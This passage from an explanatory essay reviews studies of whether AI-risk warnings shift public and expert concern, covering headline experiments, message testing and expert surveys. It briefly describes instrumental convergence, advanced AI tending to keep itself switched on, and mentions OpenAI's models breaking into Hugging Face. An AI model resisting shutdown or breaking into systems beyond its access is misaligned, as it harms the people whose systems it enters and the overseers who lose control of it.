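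The researchers used Bayes factors, which measure how strong the evidence for a change is, not how large the change is. The factor for views of AI's effect on society was about 147,000, meaning that the answers were that many times more likely if views had changed than if they had not. The result on safety testing is less certain than its factor of 37 suggests, because participants answered different questions before and after reading. If the second set invited more pessimistic answers, confidence would have appeared to fall even if views had not changed.

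Hou and colleagues had included the packet only to check that reading could change opinions at all. Their main experiment gave 718 other people neutral articles about language models or recommendation systems. Half the articles used humanlike language, such as saying that models "think", and half avoided it. The wording made almost no difference to people's views. This is weak evidence against the idea that people worry more when they see machines as more like minds, though a few pages of humanlike wording is a much weaker influence than a long conversation with a chatbot.

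The researchers tested the change among the 97 on its own, although the neutral articles would also have made a good comparison for the warnings. The best evidence therefore comes from *Existential risk narratives about AI do not distract from its immediate harms* (Hoes and Gilardi, 2025), which reports three experiments run between February and June 2024 with 10,800 participants in the United States and the United Kingdom. Hoes and Gilardi randomly assigned people to read five headlines, with short introductions, about AI's catastrophic risks, its present harms or its benefits. A control group read none.

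In the first experiment, the catastrophe headlines raised people's rating of AI's capacity to cause a catastrophe by 0.28 points on a five-point scale, equivalent to 28 in every hundred people moving up one step. The rise was similar in the third experiment, at 0.25 points. That experiment also used a ten-point scale, on which the rise was only 0.31 points and no longer statistically significant after correcting for the number of hypotheses tested.

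So warnings make people take catastrophe somewhat more seriously, even when they have not chosen to read them. However, random assignment does not rule out the possibility that participants answered to please the researchers, because only those who read alarming headlines had a hint about which answer to give. People can also rate AI as capable of causing a catastrophe without being afraid of one.

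### Do warnings of extinction distract from other harms?

Hoes and Gilardi designed their experiments to test many critics' complaint that warnings of extinction draw attention away from harm AI already does, such as spreading false information or reproducing prejudice. If people can only worry so much, more concern about catastrophe should mean less concern about everything else.

The experiments showed no consistent sign that catastrophe headlines distracted people from present harms. The second gave the critics some support, as people who read the headlines rated the impact of present harms 0.42 points lower on a ten-point scale, but the result narrowly missed statistical significance after correction. In the larger third experiment, the same rating was 0.11 points higher, a difference that could easily be chance. In the first, the headlines made people rate AI as more capable of causing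 present harms. Whatever they had read, participants thought AI was more likely to cause present harms than a catastrophe.

This preference matters to campaigners, who need people to act as well as agree. *From Catastrophic to Concrete* (Trippenbach, Scala and colleagues, 2025) tested 18 messages on 1,063 Americans in October 2025, with three messages on each of six themes: children, extinction, inequality, jobs, mental health and weapons of mass destruction. In each of 15 rounds, participants saw four messages and picked the ones most and least likely to make them do something, such as sign a petition. Messages about jobs did best, followed by those about children, and messages about extinction did worst.

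The method forces people to choose, which stops them from rating everything highly, but it measures only how strong each message is relative to the others. Someone strongly moved by all 18 messages could give the same answers as someone moved by none. The researchers did not measure concern before and after, or count how many people signed anything. People may also be poor judges of what would persuade them. A message about extinction could come last in this test and still raise concern, as the headlines did in the 2024 experiments.

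Trippenbach and colleagues suggest that people avoid reminders of their own death and find it hard to relate extinction to their lives, but acknowledge that nobody has tested these explanations directly for AI. The ranking may also have changed, because participants answered nine months before OpenAI's models broke into Hugging Face. The researchers advise campaigning on jobs and children, and using the resulting pressure to win measures such as independent audits, which would also help prevent catastrophe. They admit that governments might stop at age limits for chatbots.

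### People who already have an opinion

The small effect on the best-informed people at Harvard fits the results of other tests on experts. In *Why do Experts Disagree on Existential Risk and P(doom)?*, Field (2025) surveyed 111 people with experience of machine learning, mostly academics, and randomly gave each of them one of four readings. Three were warnings by the computer scientist Stuart Russell, the software engineer Bill Joy and the former OpenAI researcher Leopold Aschenbrenner. The fourth was a magazine article that did not mention extinction. The readings produced at most a slight rise in concern, but with fewer than 30 people per reading, the survey could have missed a small or moderate effect.

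Many of these experts had not heard the arguments before. For example, 63% knew at most the name of "instrumental convergence", the idea that advanced AI systems with very different goals would tend to pursue the same sub-goals, such as staying switched on. The least concerned experts were the least familiar with such ideas. Field concludes that better explanations would help. That may be true, but people who think the danger is imaginary also have little reason to read about it.

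The Forecasting Research Institute tested arguments for much longer. It brought together 22 people who disagreed about AI risk, some of them experts in the field and others "superforecasters", who have unusually good records of predicting world events. They read new material and debated people on the other side, with the median expert spending 31 hours and the median superforecaster 80. According to Vox's *Why can’t anyone agree on how dangerous AI will be?* (2024), neither group changed its view much. They disagreed mainly about the long-term future and about which side had to prove its case.

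An hour at Harvard therefore seems to have changed the newcomers' views more than a few dozen hours of argument changed the forecasters'. The Harvard audience had heard mostly one side from the stage, while the forecasters heard the best arguments on both sides. In the AI Impacts polls, even a short list of counterarguments reversed the effect. Warnings may work best on people who have not yet heard the counterarguments, though in public debate they usually will eventually.

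### How long the effect lasts

None of the tests on the public measured whether concern lasted. The Harvard audience answered the same evening, and participants in the 2024 experiments answered in the same session as they read the headlines. Existential Risk Observatory acknowledged that it had looked only at short-term effects. In an earlier study of 500 people, it had suggested, based on other research, that about half the effect might persist, but it did not test this.

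A follow-up would need a large sample, because detecting an effect half as big takes about four times as many people, and some participants would drop out. Such a study is feasible, since trials of AI companions have questioned more than a thousand people again after a month.

Concern may also develop later rather than simply fade. Yoshua Bengio and the video maker alarmed by the Hugging Face breach had both read arguments about AI risk years before events made the danger feel real to them. A survey taken an hour after either of them finished reading would have recorded almost no effect. Yet both might have reacted quite differently to the later events if they had never read those arguments.
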